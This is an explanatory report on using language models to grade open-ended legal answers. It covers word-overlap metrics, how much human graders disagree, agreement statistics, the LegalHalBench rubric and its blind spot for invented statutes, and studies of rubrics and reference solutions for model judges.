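# Using a Strong Language Model to Grade Legal Answers: Rubrics, Step-by-Step Scoring and Known Biases

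## Open-ended legal answers and the idea of a model as grader

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to text it receives. Since 2023, researchers have widely used these models to grade as well as to write. A strong model reads an answer by a person or another model and returns a score. The literature calls a model in this role a judge, which in this report does not mean a judge in a court. Law teachers have begun to try using these models to grade practice exams. The makers of legal benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing AI models) use them to grade sets of answers too large for any group of lawyers to have time to read.

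*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, uses the term "open-text" for open-ended prose that applies law to facts, where no answer key can list every acceptable text. A German law student gets a set of facts and writes a formal opinion that raises each legal question, states the requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result. An American student does much the same under the headings issue, rule, application and conclusion. Practising lawyers write memos and advice to clients. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) took most of its civil-law test questions from a law firm's phone and online consultations, which are very different from multiple-choice exams.

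Legal answers are hard to grade against a key, partly because a lawyer can word the same advice in countless ways, but more because the law often leaves more than one result open. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for the law faculty's exam graders, warns that sample solutions often contain only one possible route, and that any well-reasoned solution can in principle earn a good grade even if it departs from the sample. According to Nagl, German courts enforce a version of this principle, under which an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. American graders seem to reward something similar. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) examined 79 answers to one Contracts question and found that high marks were associated with writing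 about the major issues and arguing both sides while pushing hard for one conclusion, so two students could presumably push for opposite conclusions and both do well.

### Counting shared words

Before language models were used as judges, researchers usually scored free text automatically by measuring how many words it shared with a reference answer, which in law was usually written by an expert. The standard measure is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

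Scoring an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the reference is "The landlord may keep the deposit". One common form of ROUGE-1 doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. The answer "The landlord may not keep the deposit" shares all six words of the reference and scores 12/13, or .92, although it gives the client the opposite advice. "The tenant's money need not be returned" is right but shares only one word, so it scores 2/13, or .15. A newer measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym gets some credit, but it still measures resemblance to one text.

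The measures do about as badly on real legal writing as the toy case suggests. Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Legal Case Document Summarization*, asked three law experts to rate 35 machine-made summaries from 0 to 5. Seven programs had each summarized the same five Indian court cases. The experts' overall ratings correlated with ROUGE-1 at .21, with ROUGE-2 at .21, with ROUGE-L at .13 and with BERTScore at .07, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no relation. The experts also ranked some programs differently than ROUGE-L did. A program called BART-MCS, which writes its summaries in new words, beat DSDR, which copies sentences out of the judgment, by .33 to .27 on ROUGE-L across 100 test cases, but the experts gave BART-MCS 2.8 and DSDR 3.9.

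These correlations rest on five cases per program, so the second decimal is meaningless. By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024), which also dealt with legal documents, reports correlations of .6 to .8 between human ratings and both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, though they were not statistically significant. Outside law, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) may partly explain such mixed results. Its best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment is near zero when the programs being compared have similar ROUGE scores, as they commonly do in practice. ROUGE may well distinguish a terrible summary from a decent one, but it is little help in choosing between two decent legal answers.

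A language model does not necessarily grade better than a word-overlap metric. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues, 2024), two lawyers rated machine-written headnotes (the short summaries at the top of a published decision) for Swiss court rulings. Their ratings had a correlation of .26 with both the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L and the overall score from a model judge, DeepSeek-V3. On clarity and coherence, the judge's correlation with the lawyers was .07.

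### How far lawyers disagree

All of these comparisons treat the lawyers' grades as correct, but lawyers often grade differently from one another. The classic measurement comes from *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968). Sixteen American law schools put the same one-hour question in their Contracts exams, and each sent in five answers. Every participating professor then graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. By Nagl's account, there were 17 professors, and they worked without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was .58, which means that roughly 58% of the variation in the grades reflected differences between the essays, and the rest came from differences between graders and from noise.

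The average of all 17 professors' grades was much more reliable, at .96, because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual graders. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = .58 and k = 17, this gives .96, and three professors would reach about .81. Klein and Hart read .58 as high agreement, which is reasonable for a research instrument but may not seem high to a student whose paper goes to only one professor.

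In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld (2024) measured how much German graders disagree by sending 15 student scripts from a beginners' mock exam in administrative law to 23 graders. Each grader marked ten scripts, for 230 grades in all. They had the sample solution and were told to mark as they normally would. German law exams are graded from 0 to 18, with a pass at 4. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script's grades ranged from 4 to 14. Four scripts had a failing average, yet 27 of their 61 grades were passes. Hufeld estimates from the spread of the grades that only about 42% fall within a point of a script's average. The intraclass correlations for the three groups of graders were .50, .62 and .86, but their margins of error are too wide for any of them to be treated as the figure for German exams. Some graders may have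 been new to the work, but Hufeld kept them in on purpose because law faculties routinely hire first-time graders for such exams.

A judge that matched a single lawyer's grades perfectly would therefore be reproducing that lawyer's quirks along with the law.

### What a judge receives and returns

Setting up a judge mostly means writing a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt contains the question, the answer and a statement of what makes an answer good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical example, which casts the model as an expert evaluator and asks for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The model must reply with a step-by-step analysis, then a whole number. This is single-answer scoring, where the judge sees one answer and scores it.

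In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines this as a function that takes a question and two answers and returns one of the answers, so it doesn't allow ties, though other designs do. With either method, the developer can add a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written statement of what earns credit and how much.

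The two methods have different weaknesses. Comparing every answer with every other takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 4,950 for a hundred. It also produces no grade, so the answer ranked best may still be bad. Single-answer scoring needs only one model call per answer and produces a grade, but the judge may give a 7 to two answers that a careful reader could tell apart, and the same answer may get a 6 after the developer switches to a newer model.

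Most of this vocabulary goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open questions, for which they considered ROUGE useless. They wrote 80 two-part questions (the MT-Bench of the title), collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on pairs of answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, voted on the same pairs. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a human agreed 85% of the time, and two humans agreed 81% of the time. The paper's main finding, that a model agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, quickly made the method respectable.

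The agreement figure leaves out ties, including every case in which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. Leaving them out removes about a third of the votes (859 of 1,343 remain). With ties included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the models, from 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges could favour an answer for its position or length, and suspected that the judges might favour their own answers. Their questions covered areas such as writing, role-play, mathematics and coding, with no category for law, and the voters were not lawyers.

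Legal benchmarks adopted the idea late. For years, most relied on multiple choice or word overlap. According to Nagl, the leading ones have switched since 2025 to a design in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a judge model checks the answer against it. Early that year, Hu and colleagues combined older and newer measures, reporting ROUGE-L and BERTScore alongside win rates, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model's answers win.

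### Measuring agreement

Checking whether a model grades like a lawyer requires a measure of how closely their grades match. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists plain agreement, Cohen's kappa and Spearman's correlation as the usual measures. These can give very different results for the same grades.

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which both graders give the same verdict, but some of that agreement can come from chance. Suppose a lawyer and a judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each passing 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80% of the answers. But each of them passes 80 answers, so if both gave verdicts at random at those rates, they would agree on a pass 64% of the time (.8 × .8) and on a fail 4% of the time (.2 × .2), for a total of 68%.

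Cohen's kappa takes the chance part out. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (.80 − .68) / (1 − .68) = .375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A judge that passed all 100 answers without reading them would also agree with this lawyer 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

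Kappa suits categories such as pass and fail. On an 18-point scale it is too strict, because scores of 7 and 8 count as complete disagreement, just as 7 and 16 do. Weighted kappa fixes this by penalizing smaller differences less. In the quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the difference, so a gap of three points weighs nine times as much as a gap of one.

Correlation instead measures whether two sets of scores move together. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Spearman's rho does the same for their rank order. Neither measures whether one set is higher overall. Nagl points out that a correlation of one is compatible with every grade being three points too high. For example, a lawyer might give five exam scripts 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 points, while the judge gives them 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14.

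| Statistic | Value for these five scripts |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | .64 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | .69 |
| Pearson's r and Spearman's rho | 1.00 |

This judge ranks the scripts in the correct order, but it is not safe to use for deciding who passes, because it gives a passing score to the student who failed with 3 points.

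The intraclass correlation in the table belongs to the family of measures that Klein and Hart, and later Hufeld, used. It can handle any number of graders and estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from the answers themselves. The version for absolute agreement, which Hufeld reports, is lower when some graders are systematically harsher or more generous than others. Versions for consistency ignore those differences and would give the judge in the table a perfect 1.

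Studies often mix these statistics because a judge may return both categories and scores. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The paper reports a kappa of .45 for a categorical prediction and Spearman correlations of .45 to .77 for four aspects of quality. The two .45 figures are not equivalent, because kappa measures agreement on a label beyond chance and Spearman correlation measures similarity of rank order. The paper calls its kappa "substantial", but .45 is moderate on the most common verbal scale.

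A judge's correlation with human grades also has to be read differently depending on whether the comparison is with one professor or the average of several. By the arithmetic that took .58 to .96, one of Klein and Hart's professors should correlate at about .75 with the average of the others. A judge that reached .75 against such an average would therefore be doing as well as a colleague, and a judge that reached .75 against a single professor would be doing better than a colleague. Agreement of any kind still doesn't show which qualities of the essays the graders are agreeing about. Klein and Hart also gave the essays to two laymen, and the average of their grades correlated at .63 with the average of the professors'.

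## A worked case: scoring legal answers for helpfulness, relevance and completeness

Hu and colleagues published a rubric for legal answers that is short enough to go through in full. They were training a small model to answer questions about Chinese law without making up statutes, and wanted to know whether its answers were better than those of other models. They built a set of 1,988 questions called LegalHalBench ("Hal" is short for hallucination, the usual word for something a model makes up). GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, graded the answers.

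The 1,384 civil-law questions cover everyday matters such as inheritance, marriage, road accidents and loans. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference answers, and lawyers corrected them and added the statutes each answer should be based on. The other 604 questions come from criminal judgments. A program took each question from the passages on the defendant and the prosecution's facts, and each answer from the court's opinion and sentence. The lawyers spent more than 200 hours on the work, and GPT-4-turbo's drafts cost about $111.

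When the judge compares two answers, its prompt contains the rubric, the client's question and the answers, labelled A and B, but none of this reference material.

### The rubric and the four steps

The rubric has three criteria and a maximum of eight points.

| Criterion | Top level | Middle level | Bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4: actively resolves the client's question | 2: resolves part of it | 0: is off the point or resolves nothing |
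| Relevance of the cited law | 2: the law is highly relevant and directly supports the advice | 1: the law is somewhat relevant and supports the advice indirectly, or the answer cites no law | 0: the law has nothing to do with the question |
| Completeness | 2: deals with everything the client asked | 1: deals with some of it | 0: is scattered and misses what the client asked |

Hu and colleagues gave helpfulness half the points because they consider it the most important criterion, but it overlaps with completeness. An answer that deals with only one of the client's two questions will probably drop to the middle level on both criteria and lose three points for one omission.

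Giving one point to an answer that cites no law and zero to one that cites irrelevant law makes some sense, because an irrelevant statute can send a client in the wrong direction. In explaining this criterion, Hu and colleagues write that they consider only whether the cited law is relevant, not whether it is real or hallucinated. The prompt they printed covers relevance but doesn't mention whether the law exists, so GPT-4-turbo had no instruction on whether to penalize a fake law if it happened to recognize one.

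The judge works in four steps:

1. It analyses both answers on each criterion.
2. It scores both answers on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores for each answer.
4. It states its preference as "A", "B" or "Same".

The output format puts the analysis of each criterion before its scores. Hu and colleagues say their experiments showed that step-by-step reasoning is "more objective and accurate" than giving scores directly, but they report no figures for this in the paper or its appendix. It is also hard to know what they meant by "accurate", because they had no lawyers' verdicts on pairs of answers to compare with the judge's.

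They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. They also ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and counted it as a draw if the preference changed.

Hu and colleagues then used the verdicts to calculate a win rate for their trained model against each of the other models. Against GPT-4o, their model won 17.8% of the comparisons, drew 57.2% and lost 25.0%. They add the wins and draws and describe the result as an unbeaten rate of over 75%, but GPT-4o won more often than it lost. The win rate also ignores the margin of each win, so 8 against 7 counts as much as 8 against 0.

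### An invented article against no article

Suppose a client writes: "A year ago I lent a friend 50,000 yuan. We didn't agree on a repayment date or interest. Can I ask for the money back now, and can I charge interest for the year?"

The answer is in China's Civil Code, which China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* provides in English. Under Article 675, if the parties did not agree on a repayment date and the contract gives no other way to determine one, the lender may demand repayment within a reasonable period. Under Article 680, a loan bears no interest if the parties made no agreement about it. So the client can demand the money now but must give the friend a reasonable time to pay, and cannot charge interest for the past year.

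Now suppose two models give this advice in the same words. One cites nothing, while the other adds: "Article 1302 of the Civil Code provides that a lender may demand repayment of a loan with no agreed date within a reasonable period, and that a loan with no agreed interest bears none." The citation fits the question perfectly, but the Civil Code ends at Article 1260.

The table gives their scores under the rubric as Hu and colleagues describe it, along with scores for two more versions of the same advice. One cites the correct articles and the other cites Article 648, a real article about electricity supply.

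| Law cited | Helpfulness | Relevance | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Article 1302 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| None | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Real Articles 675 and 680 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Real but irrelevant Article 648 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The answer with the invented article beats the answer with no citation by 8 to 7. Swapping their order doesn't help, because it wins in both positions. It also draws with the answer that cites the correct law. A lawyer would presumably prefer the answer with no citation, since a client who quotes the invented Article 1302 in a letter to the friend, or in court, is worse off than one who quotes nothing.

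The one point gained from an invented article can make up for a lower level of completeness, but not for a lower level of helpfulness, which loses two points. With only three levels per criterion, two decent answers will often get the same marks for helpfulness and completeness, so the citation determines which one scores higher.

The rubric also has no criterion for whether the advice is correct. Suppose another model advises the client to charge 6% interest for the past year and cites an invented article that allows it. That answer resolves the question, addresses both halves of it and cites law that directly supports the advice, so a literal reading of the rubric gives it 8. GPT-4-turbo might well lower the helpfulness score because the advice is wrong, but only if it can recall Article 680.

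That relies heavily on the model's memory. Hu and colleagues warn that GPT-4-turbo may fabricate statutes, and when they used it to write training answers, they supplied it with real ones from a database. Newer models still have trouble checking citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 short legal texts, most of them excerpts from American appeal briefs, some with errors planted in the citations. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the faulty citations, a 26.2% improvement on its catch rate without them. But its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were right, was 55.0%, implying that about six in ten of its alarms were false. The GPT-4-turbo judge had no search tools and was not asked to look for fabricated citations.

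### Measuring truth separately

Hu and colleagues' project aimed to reduce invented law. They measured it with three other metrics and kept the pairwise comparison for overall helpfulness. They don't say why they left truth out of the rubric, but the division is reasonable. A program with a database can check whether an article exists more reliably than a judge working from memory, and separate figures can reveal an answer that is useful but badly sourced. They explain that one truth metric was not enough because a real statute may be irrelevant to the question, and a statute with the wrong number may still contain law that helps the client.

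The non-hallucinated statute rate is the share of statutes in a model's answers that are correct in every respect:

NHSR = (statutes with the right name, number and text) / (all statutes in the answers)

To calculate this rate, a program or a language model first extracts the statutes from the answer. A second program searches a database for the real statute closest in meaning to each one, and fixed rules then compare the name, number and text. The search would probably return Article 675 or 680 for the invented Article 1302, which would then fail because its number is wrong. The answer that cites nothing adds to neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a model can't lower its rate by leaving the law out. For the extraction step, Hu and colleagues prompt the model to skip any statute that appears without its content, so a bare "see Article 1302" could go unchecked.

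The statute relevance rate is an average of scores from 0 to 10, one for each of N statutes:

Rel = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

A language model gives the scores. If the statute is real, the model rates how well it answers the client's question. If the statute contains errors, the model rates how closely its content matches a reference statute. Article 1302 has much the same content as Articles 675 and 680, so it could score close to 10. This metric, too, can therefore give an invented statute a high score, but that does less harm here because the statute rate already counts the error.

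Legal claim truthfulness deals with the advice itself. GPT-4-turbo compares the suggestions in an answer with a reference statute and gives a score s from 0 to 5, which Hu and colleagues double to get a ten-point scale:

T = (2s₁ + 2s₂ + … + 2s_N) / N

A score of 0 means the statute prohibits what the answer suggests, and 1 means the statute partly contradicts the suggestion. A score of 3 means the statute neither supports the suggestion nor conflicts with it, 4 means indirect support and 5 means direct support. With Article 680 as the reference, the advice to charge 6% should score low. But the scale is generous, since a suggestion with no support in the statute can still get 6 out of 10 after doubling. All 16 models and training variants in the main results scored between 8.4 and 9.3.

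The three metrics can give very different pictures of the same model:

| Model | Statutes fully correct | Statute relevance | Claim truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| The trained model | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

GPT-4o-mini got fewer than one statute in a hundred completely right but scored 8.9 for truthfulness. Not all of the others were invented, because the statute rate also counts a real article as wrong if its number is wrong or the quotation is faulty. The trained model cited statutes correctly more than twice as often as GPT-4o but lost more of their pairwise comparisons than it won. A rubric that gives no extra credit for citing real law could easily produce that result, although GPT-4o may also have given better advice.

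Even a real and relevant statute may not support the advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The rule on appeals sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 when a federal agency is a party. A model that relies on the 30-day provision gives the wrong deadline, even though the provision is real and on the right subject.

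The same thing can happen with the loan. Article 676 requires a borrower who misses an agreed repayment date to pay overdue interest. A model that cites it to justify interest for the past year could do well on both statute metrics, because the statute is real and concerns interest on loans. But the citation would be a mistake, because the friends never agreed on a date. Only the truthfulness metric could catch this, and that would depend on which reference statute GPT-4-turbo received.

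Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that LegalHalBench measures part of what matters, but they also want graders to check every claim that could affect what the client does against the authority cited for it, including whether that authority applies in the right place and on the right date. Their test used 18 answers they wrote by hand, so it shows that graders can label such mistakes but not how often models make them.

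Another way to close the gap is to list invented law as an error in the judge's rubric. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for legal agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in several steps. They criticize LegalHalBench for testing only single replies. Their benchmark has 3,414 tasks, and for each item on a checklist, the judge decides whether the agent made a particular kind of error. One such error is citing a statute that doesn't exist, so citing Article 1302 would count against the answer if the judge noticed the error.

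### What the lawyers checked

Hu and colleagues tested their three truth metrics against lawyers' judgments. For the statute rate, three lawyers independently labelled 100 question-and-answer pairs according to whether the statute was hallucinated, and the majority label counted as correct. The metric agreed with the majority label 98% of the time. It seems sound even after allowing for chance agreement. On average across the 16 models and variants, about 81% of statutes failed the check, so a grader that called everything faulty might have agreed with the lawyers about 81% of the time. If the sample had a similar mix, 98% agreement would still give a kappa above .9.

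For the other two metrics, three lawyers scored 100 pairs, and Hu and colleagues compared the model's scores with the lawyers' average. For statute relevance, the Spearman and Pearson correlations were both .82. For claim truthfulness, they were .62 and .71 respectively. Claim truthfulness is the closest of the three metrics to what a client needs to know, but it has the weakest agreement. One reason may be that its scores are bunched near the top of the scale, so small differences change the ranking. Hu and colleagues don't report how far the lawyers agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell whether another lawyer would have done better than .62.

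Hu and colleagues did not test the 4-2-2 rubric in this way. No lawyer scored answers with it or voted on the pairs that GPT-4-turbo compared, although they write that models still need checking against human judgment, even though GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people more than 80% of the time. The 98% and the correlations therefore do not show whether the win rates are reliable. Testing the win rates would have been especially useful because GPT-4-turbo also wrote the answers that the trained model learned from, so it may have been judging imitations of its own work.

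## Choosing the standard: general criteria, a reference answer or a rubric for the question

Hu and colleagues' rubric has the same wording for questions about loans and inheritance disputes, so the judge model has to determine what a good answer to each question would contain. A developer can instead specify what the judge should look for, or provide something to check the answer against. The four common standards differ mainly in how much work a person must do for each question.

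| Standard | What lawyers must prepare | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria alone | One short text for all questions | Rough rankings of systems, or questions nobody has solved |
| General criteria with a reference answer | A model solution for each question | Exam cases with existing solutions |
| Task-specific rubric | A list for each question of the issues, rules and arguments that earn credit | Exams with many students, or benchmarks that will stay in use |
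| Checking the answer's own claims | Nothing, if a source document exists | Questions about a contract or another document |

For the client who lent a friend 50,000 yuan, a reference answer would be a paragraph of correct advice citing Articles 675 and 680. A task-specific rubric might give two points for saying that the client can demand the money within a reasonable period, two for saying that the client is owed no interest for the past year, and one for each of the two articles. The answer with the invented Article 1302 would get four points, the same as the answer with no citation, and the answer advising the client to charge 6% interest would lose two. A judge that checked each claim against the text of the Civil Code would find that Article 1302 does not exist.

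The main expense of writing a rubric for each question is lawyers' time. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a benchmark of practical tasks in Chinese law, took about three hours of expert work, including the rubric. At that rate, a hundred questions would take about 300 hours. A professor with 200 students can use one rubric to grade 200 scripts, but a benchmark that tests a dozen models uses each rubric only a dozen times until new models come out. General criteria take almost no time to write, which makes them tempting for a project with thousands of questions.

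### General criteria alone

Without a reference answer, a judge depends on its own knowledge of the law. Nagl cites research in which such judges agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

The clearest failure in law comes from an experiment by Wendlinger and colleagues, which *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes and follows up. Wendlinger's team had two families of open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, grade student solutions to a German criminal-law case. The prompt included a few examples but no sample solution or rubric. The best correlation with the human grades was about .06, and some were negative. Allowing partial credit, adding up points and asking for reasoning first did not improve the results. The team concluded that grading criminal-law exams was too complex for language models.

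That conclusion was premature. Al Zubaer and colleagues gave the same 71 scripts to 27 mostly newer models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 reached a quadratic weighted kappa of .31 even with the barest prompt, which stated little more than the grade range and output format. Llama-3.3-70B, a later relative of one of the models in the first experiment, scored .00 with that prompt and only .06 with both a sample solution and a rubric. So the missing standard probably wasn't the only problem in the first experiment, since a model that weak may gain almost nothing from a better standard.

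General criteria can do much better when the aim is to rank systems. Nagl reports that a judge with five general criteria ranked ten systems for writing German court press releases in nearly the same order as experts did, with a rank correlation of .94. A system's average can be about right even when the scores for single texts are inaccurate, because some of the errors cancel out, but this doesn't help a student who hands in only one script.

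### Adding a sample solution, a rubric or both

To measure how much a better standard helps, researchers have to change the standard while keeping the judge and the scripts the same. Al Zubaer and colleagues did this with four prompts: the bare prompt, one with a rubric, one with the instructor's sample solution, and one with both. Each model graded every script three times with each prompt.

They used the 71 criminal-law scripts and 16 scripts from a mock exam in public law, which Strecker and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. The criminal-law students had several months at home and wrote about 6,600 words on average, on a case involving an altered inspection sticker, a car crash and a disputed police search. The public-law students had five hours and only their law books, and wrote about 1,500 words on a resident who sued after the city ordered him to stop feeding pigeons.

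The table gives the kappas for five of the models.

| Judge | Scripts | Neither | Rubric | Solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Criminal | .31 | .56 | .39 | .60 |
| | Public | .58 | .85 | .79 | .91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criminal | .16 | .48 | .43 | .57 |
| | Public | .57 | .86 | .68 | .88 |
| GPT-5.2 | Criminal | .31 | .30 | .47 | .43 |
| | Public | .36 | .69 | .62 | .87 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal | .18 | .15 | .15 | .09 |
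| | Public | .60 | .40 | .47 | .36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Criminal | .00 | .07 | .03 | .06 |
| | Public | .01 | .18 | .12 | .17 |

Most models did better with both aids than with neither, with 23 of the 27 improving on the criminal-law scripts and 25 on the public-law scripts. GPT-5.1 was an exception. With neither aid, it had the highest score of any model on the public-law scripts, but its score fell with every addition, even though GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both gained. A law teacher could not have predicted this from the model's name or release date, so anyone who adds a rubric should compare the judge's grades with and without it on a few scripts that a person has already graded.

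Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that "structure, not detail" drives performance. A sample solution contains more law than a rubric, but it doesn't show how many points each part is worth. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-5 and Gemini well, but the pattern is much weaker across all the models. Of the 27 models, 16 did better with the rubric alone than with the solution alone on the criminal-law scripts, and 15 did on the public-law scripts. But many of the 27 could hardly grade at all. Of the 12 that reached .5 on the public-law scripts with either aid, 10 did better with the rubric.

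The gain over the bare prompt, from .31 to .56, is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of the rubric with the effect of added instructions based on the instructor's guidance for human graders. The bare prompt lacked these instructions, but the other three prompts all included them, so the comparison between rubric and solution doesn't have this problem.

Even a kappa of .91 leaves many grades noticeably off, because quadratic weighting hardly penalizes a two-point gap when grades range from 1 to 15. With both aids, GPT-5 came within one point of the instructor's grade on about 67% of the public-law scripts and was too generous by two points or more on 27%. On the criminal-law scripts, it came within one point 42% of the time.

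In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison, using GPT-5 to grade 205 student scripts from final exams at leading American law schools. The exams covered civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* By Nagl's account, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' grades at .66 to .80 with a bare prompt and at .78 to .93 with the professor's rubric. Neither scoring each rubric element separately nor comparing scripts in pairs brought any further gain.

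GPT-5 did surprisingly well with the bare prompt. Two of Klein and Hart's professors, grading without a scoring guide, would have correlated at roughly .58, and GPT-5 exceeded that on every exam with no rubric. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, because a whole exam usually gives steadier grades than Klein and Hart's single question. Still, the project began with a similar observation. Eric Posner, one of the co-authors, had run a Contracts exam through ChatGPT after grading it and found a very high correlation, although he "didn't try very hard to give guidance".

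These are correlations, so GPT-5 may still have graded more harshly or more generously than the professors. This matters less in an American course graded on a curve than for a German exam script near the pass mark.

### General criteria with a reference solution

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, has 596 exam-style cases, 581 of them from a journal for law students that had published a solution to each. Writing 581 rubrics would have been a large project, so the benchmark combines the published solutions with one set of general criteria. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, the reference solution and the answer, and scores ten dimensions of German legal writing. These include whether the result is correct, whether the answer finds the issues, how well it applies the law to the facts, and its structure and language. The scores add up to a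 total out of 100, which a fixed table converts to the 18-point scale.

Nagl and colleagues tested the judge on 45 solutions to 15 new cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person working with it, and one from a model. Three reviewers graded every solution on the same ten dimensions as the judge, without knowing its source. The judge's scores correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average scores, and its kappa on pass or fail was .60.

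The intraclass correlation among the reviewers was .63. The same calculation that gave .75 for one of Klein and Hart's professors gives a correlation of about .73 between a fourth reviewer of the same quality and the average of the other three. The judge therefore did about as well as another reviewer would have, since a difference of .03 is not meaningful with only 45 solutions.

This is far better than the near-zero results that Wendlinger and colleagues got without a reference solution. Nagl's survey, which has the same lead author as BenGER, attributes the success of such judges to the task-specific content in the reference. The reference probably helped a great deal, but the two studies also used different cases and models, with GPT-5.4-mini much newer than Llama-3 or Mixtral, and BenGER's validation has no condition without the reference solution. GPT-5's results with the bare prompt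 suggest that a newer model would have done better than Llama-3 even without a reference.

### Checking the answer's own claims

Lawyers who review an answer about a contract often go through it sentence by sentence with the contract open beside them. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, interviewed four lawyers about how they do this and built a judge that works in a similar way. It needs the contract, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. In a single prompt, the judge:

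1. splits the answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information;
2. labels a point incorrect if it contains a factual error or something made up;
3. labels a correct point irrelevant if it doesn't bear on the question, and otherwise leaves it as correct;
4. adds any important information that the answer left out, as new points with the label missing.

A program then counts the labels and calculates two scores. The first measures accuracy:

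Correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The second, relevance, combines precision, which falls when the answer contains irrelevant points, with recall, which falls when it leaves things out:

Precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

Recall = correct / (correct + missing)

Relevance = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Enguehard and colleagues give the example of a services contract and the question "What are the payment terms?" The answer states that payment follows the schedule in the applicable Statement of Services, and that a customer who chooses invoices must pay within 45 days of receiving one unless the order form specifies otherwise. The judge splits this into three points, labeling the schedule and the 45 days correct and the order form exception irrelevant. It then adds a point the answer omitted, that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer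 pays late.

With two correct points and no incorrect ones, correctness is 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is .67. If the answer had said 30 days instead of 45, one correct point would become incorrect, and both scores would fall to .50.

The label for the order form is debatable. A customer whose order form requires payment in ten days would want to know that it overrides the 45 days. If the judge had labelled that point correct, precision would be 1, recall 3/4 and relevance .86. One arguable label therefore changes the score by almost .2. All points also count equally, so a wrong payment deadline lowers the score no more than a wrong clause number does.

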